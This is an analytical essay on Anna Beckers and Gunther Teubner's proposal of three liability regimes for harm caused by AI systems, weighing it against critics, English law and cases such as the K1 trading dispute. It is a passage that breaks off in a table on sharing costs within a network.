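# Anna Beckers on three liability regimes for AI systems

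## What problem do Beckers and Teubner set out to solve?

Anna Beckers is Professor of Private Law and Social Theory at Maastricht University. She and Gunther Teubner, emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, have developed a theory of who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which they set out at length in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022). They think that existing law leaves some victims of AI with nobody to sue, and that no single new rule would fix this because AI systems cause harm in three different ways.

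Beckers came to AI liability from the law of large companies. Her 2015 book, *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes*, grew out of her doctoral and postdoctoral research and deals with global self-regulation by companies and its place in national private law. Since 2023 she has led CHAINLAW, a project on how law helps organise global value chains, the strings of firms across many countries that turn raw materials into finished goods. Maastricht University's profile of her, *Anna Beckers*, lists a chapter on "fragmented corporate personhood", and the university also notes her interest in social systems theory, which describes society as a set of systems (law, the economy, science) that each run on their own logic. All of this feeds into the work on AI. Company lawyers already work with legal persons that aren't human, so moving on to software is a smaller step for them than it may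 seem.

### Four routes to compensation

Tort law, which makes people compensate others for harm outside any contract, offers several grounds for making someone pay for an injury.

Fault liability falls on a person who broke a duty of care. A cyclist who looks at a phone and knocks over a pedestrian pays, because a careful cyclist would have watched the road. In English law the main form is negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm summary, explains that the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss.

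Strict liability holds people responsible for a source of danger regardless of how careful they were. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay if it bites the postman, however well the owner trained it. Product liability makes producers responsible for defects in what they make. If bad wiring in a new kettle starts a fire, the manufacturer must pay for the damage, and the buyer need not show that anyone in the factory was careless.

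Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong. When a supermarket worker carelessly drops a crate on a customer's foot, the supermarket pays, even if the managers chose and trained the worker well. But the worker must have done something wrong, so the supermarket is not vicariously liable if the worker took every care.

### When everyone was careful

Suppose the supermarket replaces the worker with a shelf-stacking robot. The managers chose a reputable model and maintained it, and the manufacturer built and tested it as well as anyone knew how. The robot misjudges a gap, and the crate lands on the customer's foot. No human broke a duty, and the customer can't prove a defect. The supermarket can't be held liable for the robot's wrong either, because the robot is not a person. The customer therefore gets no compensation, but would have received it if the worker had made the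 same mistake.

Beckers and Teubner (2024), in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, the German edition of their book, use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where algorithms acting autonomously make wrong decisions and cause damage, but current law makes nobody liable because the humans involved did nothing wrong. They admit that this sounds absurd. They explain that private lawyers have to treat whatever a computer does as if it were the conduct of the people behind it. If those people have met their duties, only machine failure remains, and nobody is liable for that. They cite, among other authorities, a ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a faulty traffic light.

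The victims then bear the loss, while society increasingly depends on algorithms. Beckers and Teubner take up the philosopher Christian List's warning that companies could hand high-risk decisions to AI systems and then use the systems' autonomy to avoid responsibility. The sociologist Carsten Ochs (2025), reviewing the German edition, highlights the economic side of this worry, which is that people who are not held liable for the harm they cause will do too much of whatever causes it.

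The phrase is older than the book. FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, the programme for an April 2026 workshop in Erlangen, credits Matthias (2004) with the claim that artificial systems create situations in which no one can be held responsible. Beckers and Teubner ask who compensates the victim, whereas philosophers mostly ask whom to blame. They find the gap in three situations: a trading program loses a client's money for reasons nobody can explain; journalists and their document-sorting software together produce a false accusation against a company; and trading algorithms that each work correctly trigger one another and crash a market.

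### How the theory changed

Teubner had the outline before he began collaborating with Beckers. He published it in a long German article, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (Teubner 2018), and summarised it in English in *Digital Personhood?*, a post on an Oxford law blog. In the post he named an autonomy risk, an association risk and a network risk. He also held that all his solutions required limited legal personhood, meaning legal capacity only for particular purposes, such as acting as someone's agent.

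The main change since then is in who or what gets that capacity. The fullest outside account of the English book is a 2023 review by Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó. The next version is Beckers and Teubner's 2023 article "Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct" in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*.

| Version | Algorithm acting for a user (actant) | Human-machine association (hybrid) | Interconnected algorithms (crowd or swarm) |
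|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Teubner alone | Limited personhood | Limited personhood | Limited personhood for the risk pool |
| 2022, English book | Limited personhood | Limited capacity for the network | Personhood irrelevant |
| 2023, Yale article | Limited personhood | Algorithm is a network node; personhood of the association is a future option | Part of a risk pool, no personhood |
| 2024, German edition | Partial legal capacity | Full legal subject in future law; network liability under present law | Compulsory risk pool |

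Beckers and Teubner's position on actants has not changed. They dropped personhood for risk pools early. A legal person serves no purpose once lawyers stop looking for a responsible actor and let a fund pay. Their position on hybrids is less settled. In the Yale article they reserve personhood for digital assistance and call the personhood of associations a step that would "break completely new ground". A year later they propose that step for future legislation, and they propose full subjecthood. A reader who knows only the Yale article will therefore think them more cautious than they are.

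The German edition is a heavy revision in other ways too. Its authors added a case on ChatGPT and renamed the crowds swarms, a word they had already used in the Yale article. (Most people cite the English book as 2021. Maastricht's own repository dates it to 27 January 2022.)

### From machine behaviour to a liability rule

Beckers and Teubner's argument starts from a computer science classification of machine behaviour. In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues divided it into individual (what one algorithm does), hybrid (what humans and machines do together) and collective (what many machines do in interaction). Beckers and Teubner call writing one liability rule for each type, without further analysis, a short circuit from technology to law.

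They put "socio-digital institutions" between the two. These are stable sets of social expectations about how algorithms behave in a given kind of use. They matter because code alone doesn't settle what an algorithm is to the people who deal with it. For example, someone who uses a language model to check spelling has a tool and keeps every decision. Someone who tells the same model to negotiate with suppliers and place orders has handed decisions over, and the suppliers will expect the orders to be honoured. The two uses create different expectations, and different things can go wrong in each.

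Individual machine behaviour matters for liability in digital assistance, where a person or firm delegates a task to an algorithm that has real choices to make in carrying it out. The danger is the autonomy risk, which arises because the user no longer controls those choices. Beckers and Teubner consider this different in kind from the danger of an exploding boiler. The harm comes from a bad decision, as it might with a human assistant, so they want the user to be liable for it as an employer would be.

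In a human-machine association, people and algorithms work so closely together that nobody can trace a decision to any one of them. The association can then do wrong even though every member did its part properly, which Beckers and Teubner call the association risk. They would attribute the wrong to the association as a whole and make those who profit from it and control it pay.

When algorithms cause damage collectively, no human is involved while it happens. The algorithms react to one another faster than anyone could step in, and the rest of society is exposed to the result. Beckers and Teubner propose that the industry pay into a fund to cover this interconnectivity risk.

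This last link looks like the weakest. Beckers and Teubner describe collective machine behaviour as "a purely technological matter", with no communication between humans and algorithms. If that is right, it's hard to see which social expectations make up the institution. Technical interconnection seems to determine the rule by itself, which is the short circuit they warned against. Ochs notices a related tension in the underlying theory. For swarms, Beckers and Teubner follow systems theory in treating technology and society as separate worlds. For hybrids, they draw on actor-network theory, whose central premise is that no such separation exists. Ochs still finds the resulting liability framework coherent and tells lawyers not to worry about the tension.

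Beckers and Teubner deliberately choose social theory over economics. They accept that economists can explain what incentives a liability rule creates for taking care. But they object that economists have little interest in whether victims are compensated or in ecological damage, and tend to treat collective actors as shorthand for bundles of contracts, which leaves no way to identify a wrong attributable to the group itself.

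Real products can be hard to sort into the three categories, which matters because the category determines who pays. García-Micó gives Google's autocomplete function, which suggests search terms as a user types, as an example of interconnectivity, but Beckers and Teubner mention it in the Yale article as an example of digital assistance.

### Neither one rule nor a rule for every machine

Many scholars would prefer one liability rule for all AI. Some see algorithms as tools and want strict liability, while others see them as agents and want vicarious liability. A few would make the AI system itself a legal person that pays for the damage it causes. Beckers and Teubner concede that a single rule copes better with risks that nobody has thought of yet, but they object that each proposed rule fits one situation and fails in the others. Strict liability for the operator is unfair when the programmers,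 the producer or a whole industry created the danger. Making every algorithm in a crashing market a legal person would not help a victim, who would still have to find the responsible one among thousands.

The opposite approach is to write separate rules for cars, surgical robots, lawnmowers and so on. This lets legislators build on experience and adjust each rule as the technology changes. But Beckers and Teubner expect it to produce endless special rules that are also unfair, because legislators will act on whatever seems politically urgent and listen to whichever industry lobbies best. They ask why strict liability should protect people from algorithmic errors on the road but not in hospital. They appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that one technology should not face heavier legal burdens than another that does the same job.

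The equal-treatment argument is stronger than the argument about the number of rules. Lawyers can cope with a large, untidy set of rules, but two victims of the same kind of error who get different legal answers have a real grievance. Beckers and Teubner still allow a legislator to depart from neutrality for good policy reasons, but they put the burden of argument on whoever wants the departure. García-Micó's praise for the book's "sectorial approach" is confusing, because by sectors he means the three socio-digital institutions.

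### Is the gap real?

The whole case for the three regimes depends on there being harms for which careful humans owe nothing. Daria Kim (2023), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, raises one general objection in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. She does not discuss Beckers and Teubner. She mainly criticizes the language of the European Commission's impact assessments, which describe AI as autonomous, unpredictable and opaque. But Beckers and Teubner use much the same vocabulary, so the objection applies to them too.

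Kim's case is partly technical. A machine-learning system, she writes, fits a mathematical function to data and then uses it to compute outputs. The same input under the same conditions produces the same output, and the system cannot disregard the objective its developers trained it on. People chose the model and the data and decided where to use the result. On this view, human control over AI is spread among many people but has not disappeared, and it is more accurate to call harm "mediated" by AI than caused by it. Kim compares such harm to a brick falling on a passer-by. Gravity, flaws in the building and the pedestrian's choice of route all contribute, and courts regularly handle cases with several causes. They sometimes ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, and sometimes divide the damages according to how likely each defendant is to have caused it. Kim fears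 that talk of autonomy will lead legislators to underrate prevention and courts to miss the human conduct behind a harmful output.

Beckers and Teubner can accept nearly all of the computer science. García-Micó reports that they call algorithms "nothing but streams of information" in the English book. For them, an algorithm becomes an actor because people treat it as one, and even a wholly deterministic program can be an actor as long as nobody involved can foresee what it will do. The 2018 version is easier to challenge because Teubner wrote there that software agents act autonomously when they pursue their own goals and no longer merely respond to stimuli. Kim would deny that any machine-learning system of her day did so.

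Beckers and Teubner's better reply to Kim is about fault. Kim shows that the causal chain always includes humans, but negligence requires that at least one of them breached a duty. Dividing damages by likelihood helps when several people were careless and nobody knows whose carelessness caused the harm. Under a fault rule, though, it gives the victim nothing when everyone was careful. Kim doesn't claim otherwise, and leaves open whether fault or strict liability should be the general standard.

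Kim's article does weaken the case that liability gaps are common. If courts expect professional developers to test and monitor their systems by the best current methods, as she recommends, they will find a breach in more accidents, and the gap will shrink. On the other side, the Yale article offers three cases, one of them partly invented for illustration. These can show that such gaps are possible, but not that they are common.

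The other challenge comes from practising lawyers. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on unintended harm. It does not bind the courts, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that they have widely cited the group's earlier statements on other technologies. The Taskforce thinks English judges can handle AI by extending existing doctrines case by case. Detailed summaries by two law firms, A&O Shearman and Mishcon de Reya (*AI and liability*, 2026), do not mention Beckers and Teubner, so this too is a general position rather than a reply to their book. The one personal link is Jacob Turner, whom Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) names as a drafter, and whose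 2018 book the Yale article lists among the proposals for vicarious liability.

The statement narrows the gap in one important respect, because some duties are "non-delegable". A hospital must keep its patients safe, and an employer must provide a safe system of work, whoever or whatever does the job. A&O Shearman gives the example of a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. This is very close to the result Beckers and Teubner want from their first regime, and it does not require making the software a legal person. Their claim that nobody is liable is therefore too broad, at least for England.

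Outside such special relationships, though, the Taskforce's account supports Beckers and Teubner's claim of a responsibility gap more than its confident tone suggests. Mishcon de Reya reports that there can be no vicarious liability for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality. The Taskforce also suggests relaxing the proof of causation when several parties each "materially contributed" to a harm, but that doctrine applies to parties who each breached a duty, and in the hybrid case nobody did. Strict product liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, not when it is pure software. According to A&O Shearman, those who develop or operate AI will generally not be liable to people with whom they have no contract unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault.

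The Taskforce also discusses AI agents, which take a broad instruction and work out the sub-tasks with little human input. It accepts that courts may find it hard to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops further. Beckers and Teubner, too, would leave part of that development to judges. In the Yale article, they argue that courts could recognise the limited legal capacity of algorithms, as they have for certain associations of people.

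## Who pays when an AI system acts for a user?

Beckers and Teubner argue that the user pays, just as an employer pays for an assistant's mistakes. They call this principal-agent liability. The principal is the person or firm that hands over a task, and the agent is the algorithm that carries it out.

### The autonomy risk

Suppose a vegetable wholesaler lets an AI agent buy stock, schedule deliveries and answer messages. The autonomy risk is that the wholesaler's staff can no longer stop a bad decision. Ochs reports that the German edition breaks this risk down further. Outsiders may be unable to pick out a single decision in the stream of processing. The user and the assistant can hardly spell out a shared understanding of the task. The assistant has wide discretion, may depart from what the user wanted, and follows its instructions rigidly whatever the context. Software told to buy tomatoes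 at any price might pay ten times the usual rate, whereas a human buyer with the same orders would phone the boss first.

In a 2019 essay for the German blog *Verfassungsblog*, Teubner set three tests for whether a program creates this risk. The software must have to choose between alternatives, and it must choose by trading off several criteria. Its programmer must be unable to predict the choice or explain it afterwards, and able to correct the program only after something has gone wrong. A thermostat fails these tests. The wholesaler's agent, which weighs price against freshness and delivery time, probably passes. Teubner doesn't require the software to learn or rewrite itself, since he sees no reason to deny victims compensation just because a human makes the corrections.

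### The rule

In the Yale article, Beckers and Teubner make the user liable under five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to take autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully, and no programmer could foresee or explain what it did.
4. Its action amounts to a breach of a duty of care, in contract or in tort.
5. The claimant can prove that the action caused the damage.

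If all five conditions hold, the user is "exclusively liable as principal". Compensation then follows the ordinary rules of contract and tort, so it covers more than bodily injury and property damage. This matters for software that handles money and documents, where the victim usually loses only money.

Teubner rejects strict liability statutes as a model for two reasons. They regularly exclude purely financial loss, and they apply even when nobody has acted wrongfully, since they cover dangerous but permitted activities such as running a power plant. Algorithmic decisions often cost somebody money lawfully. If the wholesaler's agent finds a cheaper grower and drops the old one, the old grower is worse off but has no claim, and nobody thinks it should have one.

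The requirement that no programmer can explain the decision looks like a mistake. If a programmer could have foreseen the error, somebody was probably careless, and the victim can sue for negligence. But a programmer may be able to explain an error afterwards without having been careless. Read literally, the rule then denies the victim a claim against the user. An employer, by contrast, remains liable when a worker explains how a mistake happened. Under this rule, better tools for explaining AI decisions would also leave more victims without compensation.

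### Legal capacity without a bank account

Beckers and Teubner want to apply two existing legal rules to algorithms, and García-Micó notes in his review that both rules presuppose that the one who acted is a person. Agency law, under which one person makes contracts for another, requires an agent who can make a binding statement. Vicarious liability requires a helper who can commit a wrong. Beckers and Teubner give algorithms limited legal personhood only to meet these requirements, and what that status includes depends on what the algorithm is doing.

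In Teubner's view, when the wholesaler's software agent orders tomatoes, it has the capacity to represent the wholesaler. It makes the offer itself, in the wholesaler's name, and the contract binds the wholesaler and the grower. Most German lawyers would instead treat the offer as the wholesaler's own statement, even if nobody there knew of it, which Teubner calls an untenable fiction. The usual objection to his view is that software isn't aware of making a binding statement. He replies that Germany's Federal Court of Justice no longer requires such awareness. The court asks whether others could fairly take the conduct as binding, and whether whoever made the statement should have realised this. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such social norms into software.

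Judges elsewhere have decided cases without the concept of electronic agents, at least for simpler programs. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about mistaken trades, the court looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the software. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), an analysis by practising lawyers, says the judge did so because the program was "largely deterministic". That approach is much harder to use if the programmer could not have predicted the trade.

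Now suppose the wholesaler has promised a restaurant a delivery by noon and the agent sends the van elsewhere. Here the algorithm has the capacity to perform the wholesaler's contract and therefore to breach it. Teubner bases this on equal treatment. The wholesaler would be liable for a human dispatcher's breach under section 278 of the German Civil Code, and Teubner sees no reason why it should escape liability by replacing the dispatcher with software.

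In tort, the algorithm has the capacity to commit a wrong against a stranger. If the agent falsely tells customers that a rival's lettuce is contaminated, the wholesaler must compensate the rival. German law is an awkward model here because section 831 of the German Civil Code lets an employer escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised its worker carefully. A similar defence for users of software would reopen the responsibility gap. The five conditions in Beckers and Teubner's rule include no such defence, so the rule is stricter than German law on human helpers.

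The algorithm needs no assets to act for a user because it never owes anything. A fifteen-year-old with no money can likewise sell ice cream for a kiosk, and the kiosk's owner must honour the sales and deal with the complaints.

An algorithm's lack of assets does cause trouble when it exceeds its authority. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), a reply to Teubner on the same blog, the German private lawyer Marietta Auer points out that agency law makes agents personally liable for exceeding their authority, which discourages people from doing it. She can't see how the threat of liability would influence software, and thinks programmers should build the limits in instead. If the wholesaler refuses the tomato order because the agent had no authority to place it, the grower could sue a human agent but would get nothing from an algorithm without money. To protect the grower, Beckers and Teubner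 would have to bind the principal to unauthorised orders too, at least where the seller had no reason for suspicion. Their general statement that the principal is bound doesn't settle whether it covers such orders.

A court may also reach the right result without treating the AI system as an electronic person. Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) describes a Canadian dispute, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was an agent, servant or representative. The tribunal found it remarkable to suggest that a chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. Beckers and Teubner would also make the airline pay, but on the ground that the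 chatbot is its agent. The case was easy because the tribunal could find the airline itself negligent, so it didn't have to decide whether a company must pay when it has taken every care.

### The reasonable algorithm

If an algorithm can act wrongfully, a court needs a way to tell when it has. Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. The equivalent for software is a "reasonable algorithm", a phrase from the title of a 2018 article by Karni Chagal-Feferkorn. Beckers and Teubner list the article among the proposals for vicarious liability. Under this standard, the court would compare what the system did with what a competent system would have done in the same role and with the same information. The court could do this even though the system has no mind, because it would be comparing conduct. Teubner similarly notes that private law increasingly judges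 human fault by objective standards.

Beckers and Teubner apply the same standard to AI agents as to human helpers. Ochs quotes them as holding the user liable for an algorithmic assistant "in gleichem Maße" (to the same degree) as for a human one. So if the wholesaler's agent makes a scheduling error that no competent dispatcher would make, the agent has acted wrongfully.

Comparing a program with a person works less well where people and machines are good at different things. A program that checks ten thousand invoices overnight might miss a crude forgery that any clerk would have spotted, and also a subtle pattern of fraud that no clerk could have found but most rival programs would have. By a human standard, only the missed forgery is a breach. By the standard of comparable programs, the missed pattern is a breach, and the missed forgery may not be if all such programs share the weakness.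 Beckers and Teubner's argument from equal treatment supports the human standard as a minimum, since otherwise a victim would lose protection when a firm switched to software. The argument doesn't settle whether users should be liable when their software fails to do better than a human. In contract cases that may depend on what the user promised, but where the victim is a stranger, judges would have to decide.

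Judges would also have to avoid treating every bad result as proof of a bad decision, because that would in effect make the user strictly liable.

### The robo-advice case

Beckers and Teubner apply their rule to a dispute about a computer called K1, which gauged investors' mood from online sources and used it to predict the prices of US stock futures. In their version, the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li sues the broker Raffaele Costa for $23 million. Most of the loss, over $20 million, came on 14 February 2018 through a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Although the money was Li's, Costa is the user because he owed Li the service and gave the work to K1.

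They first ask whether Costa broke his own duties as an investment intermediary. If Li can prove that he did, Li wins without any new theory. Otherwise, they turn to the five conditions.

Delegation is easy to show if Costa had agreed to manage Li's portfolio and used K1 to do it. K1 must also have made autonomous decisions, and Beckers and Teubner count the stop-loss as one. They treat K1 as a black box whose decisions humans could not understand, so nobody could have foreseen or explained the error. Causation is also fairly easy to show because the sale turned a falling price into a real loss, although the amount depends on what a better stop-loss would have saved.

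The difficult condition is breach of duty. Beckers and Teubner simply state that the stop-loss order was unlawful. But the purpose of a stop-loss is to limit losses, and losing money on a trade is not in itself a breach. Li would have to show that a competent portfolio manager would have set the level differently or not used one that day. Unless Li has to show this, it's unclear how their rule differs in this case from strict liability, which they reject because it would make Costa pay for lawful trades too.

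If Li can show a breach, Costa alone pays as principal, even if he chose and supervised K1 perfectly. He also pays for purely financial loss, which is the only kind Li suffered.

### What happened in court

In the real litigation, Costa's investment management firm, Tyndaris, sued Li's company for about $3 million in unpaid fees, according to Simmons & Simmons, whose lawyers had read the court papers. Li's company counterclaimed for its losses, saying that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

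Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index that morning, predicting a rise. The index fell after unexpectedly high inflation figures, and the fund lost $20.5 million when the position hit a stop-loss of 1.4 percent. Prices recovered within hours, and Li's lawyers called the stop-loss threshold "crude and inappropriate".

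The two sides disagreed about who had set the stop-loss level. Li said Costa had told him that K1 would use its deep-learning capability each day to find a suitable level. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes of 42.cx, the Austrian company that built K1, said its designers never meant K1 to decide on stop-losses.

If Costa and Mattes were right, the stop-loss was a human decision that a machine carried out, and the order that Beckers and Teubner call wrongful does not meet their own condition of autonomy. K1 would still have chosen to buy, but a wrong forecast isn't enough for a breach. Li's claim also concerned what people at Tyndaris had told him, and existing law can deal with misrepresentation. The real dispute is therefore poor evidence of a responsibility gap. A hypothetical version in which K1 set the threshold and nobody misled anyone would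 illustrate the gap better.

No judge ruled on any of this. Collyer Bristow reports that the parties settled in May 2020.

### Should the producer pay instead?

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, criticizes the e-person, a proposed AI legal person that would itself be liable for the harm it causes. He argues in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that an e-person without money would leave victims with nothing and protect the manufacturers and operators behind it from liability. Legislators could require minimum capital or insurance, but manufacturers and operators would have to fund it. The e-person would then only pass their money on, and victims would bear any loss above the limit. If there are good reasons to cap liability, Wagner would rather have legislators do so openly.

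This is a good argument against e-persons, but it doesn't apply to limited legal personhood. The wholesaler's agent has no separate fund to which a court could limit the victim's claim. If the agent does wrong, the victim can claim against the wholesaler's own assets, so limited personhood exposes the wholesaler to liability rather than shielding it. Beckers and Teubner also reject e-persons for current systems. They think full personhood would make sense only if algorithms became economic actors that pursued their own interests.

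Wagner's other argument, about control, does challenge the regime. The driver of an ordinary car determines its speed and direction, but the user of a fully autonomous car is only a passenger, and bus passengers aren't liable when the bus hits someone. The manufacturer programmed the system and can usually improve it through updates. Wagner concludes that the threat of liability should fall on the manufacturer, since people who can't prevent harm by taking more care should not be strictly liable for it. Users would remain liable for their own fault and under existing strict rules, such as those for car keepers in Germany. Wagner is criticising the European Parliament's plan for strict operator liability, not vicarious liability, but his argument also applies to Beckers and Teubner's rule, because a user who pays under it may have taken every possible care.

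Wagner accepts that a user can still reduce harm by using the system less, but expects manufacturers to achieve the same effect by charging more for heavier use. That seems plausible for cars but less so for general-purpose software, where the seller may not know whether a customer wants help with party invitations or with a billion-dollar portfolio. In the K1 dispute, for example, Mattes said, according to Financial Advisor, that his company's software generated signals about investors' mood and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. On that account, his company had no say in how much money was at stake.

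In the Yale article, Beckers and Teubner reply to other writers that the user chose to delegate. They argue that each party creates a different risk and should bear it. The producer is responsible for programming, manufacturing and monitoring, and the user for handing over the decision. This is convincing for Costa, who would be in business with K1 and could price the risk into his fees. The bus comparison even supports them here, because a bus company pays for its driver's mistakes, and Costa is more like the company than the passenger. Their argument is much less convincing for someone who buys a self-driving car because they can no longer see well enough to drive. Their rule covers any "human principal (or an organization)", but a version limited to businesses would avoid much of Wagner's objection.

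Beckers and Teubner make the user "exclusively" liable, which is hard to reconcile with two of their other claims. They object that strict liability burdens operators with dangers that others created, and they insist that product liability "certainly remains applicable". The most charitable reading is that the user alone bears the autonomy risk and the producer separately bears the risk of defects. Ochs supports this reading, since he describes the regime as covering wrongs that stem from the algorithm's autonomy and not from misconduct by programmers, manufacturers, distributors or operators.

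In practice the two risks will often overlap. If K1 made a decision that no reasonable algorithm would make, Li could argue that K1 was defective. He should then be able to sue Costa for the wrong decision and the producer for the defect, so Costa isn't exclusively liable in any ordinary sense. It would be clearer to say that the user is the only person liable *as principal*, and that other grounds of liability are unaffected. The rule should also specify whether a user who has paid can recover from the producer. Beckers and Teubner provide for such claims among the participants in their network regime but not here. For a small firm that uses a large company's model, this could matter more than who pays first.

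### Human dignity and social role

Teubner reports that some German lawyers object to any legal personhood for software on constitutional grounds, appealing to free will and human dignity. He finds this inconsistent. If delegating decisions to algorithms violates the constitution, he argues, the state should ban it rather than allow it and then treat the decisions as if nobody had delegated them.

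Auer answers that only humans have dignity, and that there is nothing to ban because only humans make autonomous decisions in the legal sense. In private law, she argues, autonomy means the ability to take responsibility for one's own life through law, for instance by making contracts, and unpredictable software lacks this ability. She thinks Teubner uses a term that belongs to people for a technical risk of a kind also found in road traffic and construction.

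Teubner bases legal status on the part an entity plays in social dealings, especially business, and not on intelligence, empathy or consciousness. He doesn't claim that software has a mind. He compares algorithms with companies, which he understands as chains of communication rather than groups of people. A company feels nothing, yet it can own property and sue. The wholesaler's agent would get far fewer rights. This seems enough to answer the concern about dignity, because limited personhood gives software no claim against any human being and only makes humans pay for what their software does.

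Auer's stronger objection is that a social role doesn't by itself call for legal status. Ecosystems are complex communities too, she notes, and if she had to choose, she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests and ponds. She wants courts to demand more care from those who program and use software, and to adjust the burden of proof. She adds that the law leaves most accidental losses with the people who suffer them, so an uncompensated victim is not automatically a scandal. She also rejects Teubner's comparison of software with human helpers, because software has no reason to be careful, unlike a worker whose employer might reclaim the damages.

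That last point leaves out the effect on the employer. Making a firm liable for a clumsy worker also encourages it to hire a better one, just as making it liable for bad software would encourage it to buy better software. But Auer is right that personhood isn't strictly necessary. A legislature could make users liable for their software's wrongful decisions as if an employee had made them. Beckers and Teubner's construction is most useful where no such statute exists, because a court that recognised the algorithm's limited capacity could apply existing rules on agents and helpers.

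## Who pays when no single person or system can be blamed?

Beckers and Teubner propose that the members of a human-machine team share the cost of its mistakes, and that an industry fund pay for harm caused by algorithms triggering one another.

### How a group can do wrong when nobody in it did

The association risk builds on an idea from organisations, that a group can do wrong even though every member did its part properly. A bank can mislead its customers when one department writes an accurate brochure, another later changes the product, and neither has reason to check with the other. People then say that the bank misled its customers, although no employee did. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, extend this idea to groups that include software. They argue that when human and algorithmic actions are tightly interwoven, the group's decision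 cannot be traced to any one contribution, so holding individuals accountable no longer works.

The Yale article also cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who is known for a puzzle about group voting that also works when the group includes software. Imagine a newspaper that will accuse a company of tax fraud only if a leaked document is genuine, the document refers to this company and not a namesake, and the payment it records was illegal. A reporter, an editor and a program each assess all three points, and the majority decides each point. The reporter doubts that the document is genuine, the editor suspects a namesake, and the program rates the payment as probably legal. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the newspaper publishes, although all three members would have rejected the accusation as a whole.

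But somebody chose that voting procedure, and they were negligent if a careful editor would have asked whether anyone believed the whole story. In that case, the company can sue under existing law. The association risk covers only cases where the procedure was also sensible.

Beckers and Teubner also mix two problems that call for different remedies. Early in the Yale article, they say the gap arises when nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the humans erred. Later they describe a case in which everyone behaved correctly. If somebody erred, the victim's problem is proving who, and a legislator could help by making the newspaper keep records or prove that it took care. A court needs the idea of a wrong by the group only if everyone behaved correctly.

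### Network liability

Under the rule in the Yale article, the victim can claim from the network if principal-agent liability doesn't apply and six conditions hold:

1. Humans and machines cooperated.
2. They reached an unlawful decision.
3. Their activities were densely intertwined.
4. Nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm.
5. Nobody can establish causal links between individual actions and the damage.
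6. The claimant can prove that the collective decision caused the damage.

The court then attributes the wrongful act to the hybrid as a whole, so the victim doesn't have to work out who did what. Since the hybrid has no money, the court channels the liability to its members: the producers, programmers and traders of the software, and the people who work with it. Beckers and Teubner think this is fair because the members built the network, control it at least indirectly and profit from it. They model this on American enterprise liability and *Gesamthandshaftung*, a German form of joint liability for people who hold assets together.

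Beckers and Teubner adapt their test case from the Panama Papers, an investigation in which an international consortium of journalists used software to analyse a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. In their fictional version, the team accuses innocent people or companies, even though the software labelled and selected documents as its programmers intended and the journalists reviewed the results diligently.

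Cooperation is obvious here, and the false story clearly caused the damage. The activities were densely intertwined if the software decided which documents the journalists saw and the journalists' notes shaped what it picked next. Unlawfulness is much harder to show. Many legal systems protect journalists who research a matter of public interest carefully and still get it wrong. If that protection applies, the publication was lawful and the claim fails at the second condition. To meet that condition, the victim would need a standard of care for the whole newsroom, based on what a competent team of journalists and software would have published, but the Yale article doesn't provide one.

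In England the victim may not need network liability. A newspaper that prints a false and damaging accusation is usually liable there, even if it was careful, unless it has a defence. The adapted case therefore shows a gap in liability only where the law requires fault for defamation, or where a defence protects each journalist but shouldn't protect the team.

### Who gets the first bill?

The Yale article contains more than one answer. In their general explanation, Beckers and Teubner make every member liable for its own share, unless one company coordinates the network through contracts. That company, usually the producer, is then primarily liable and can recover from the others. In their formal rule, the producer is always the main target. When they discuss the Panama Papers, they let the victim sue the "central node", which could be either the news organisation that controls the work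 or the producer of the algorithm.

The German edition is friendlier to victims. Ochs reports that the injured party can go to any member of the association as a "one stop shop". That member pays in full and then recovers from the operators, owners, manufacturers and suppliers according to their shares. (The idea wasn't new in 2024, since *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* already had a heading for it.)

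The one-stop shop could let a falsely accused company in Munich sue a local newspaper instead of a software producer in California. If one member of the network goes bankrupt, the loss also falls on whoever paid the victim, rather than on the victim. But the victim could demand full compensation from a freelance journalist who did nothing wrong. A sensible version would let victims choose only among the businesses in the network.

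The shares depend on economic benefit and control, but Beckers and Teubner give no formula for calculating them. This matters when, in an invented example, a news organisation pays the victim €1 million and then seeks contributions from the software producer and from a contractor that adapted the software for the investigation.

| Member | Share of benefit | Share of control | Final cost if both count equally | Final cost if control counts double |
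|---|---|---|---|---|
| News organisation | 80% | 30% | €550,000 | €466,667 |
| Software producer | 10% | 60% | €350,000 | €433,333 |
| Contractor | 10% | 10% | €100,000 | €100,000 |

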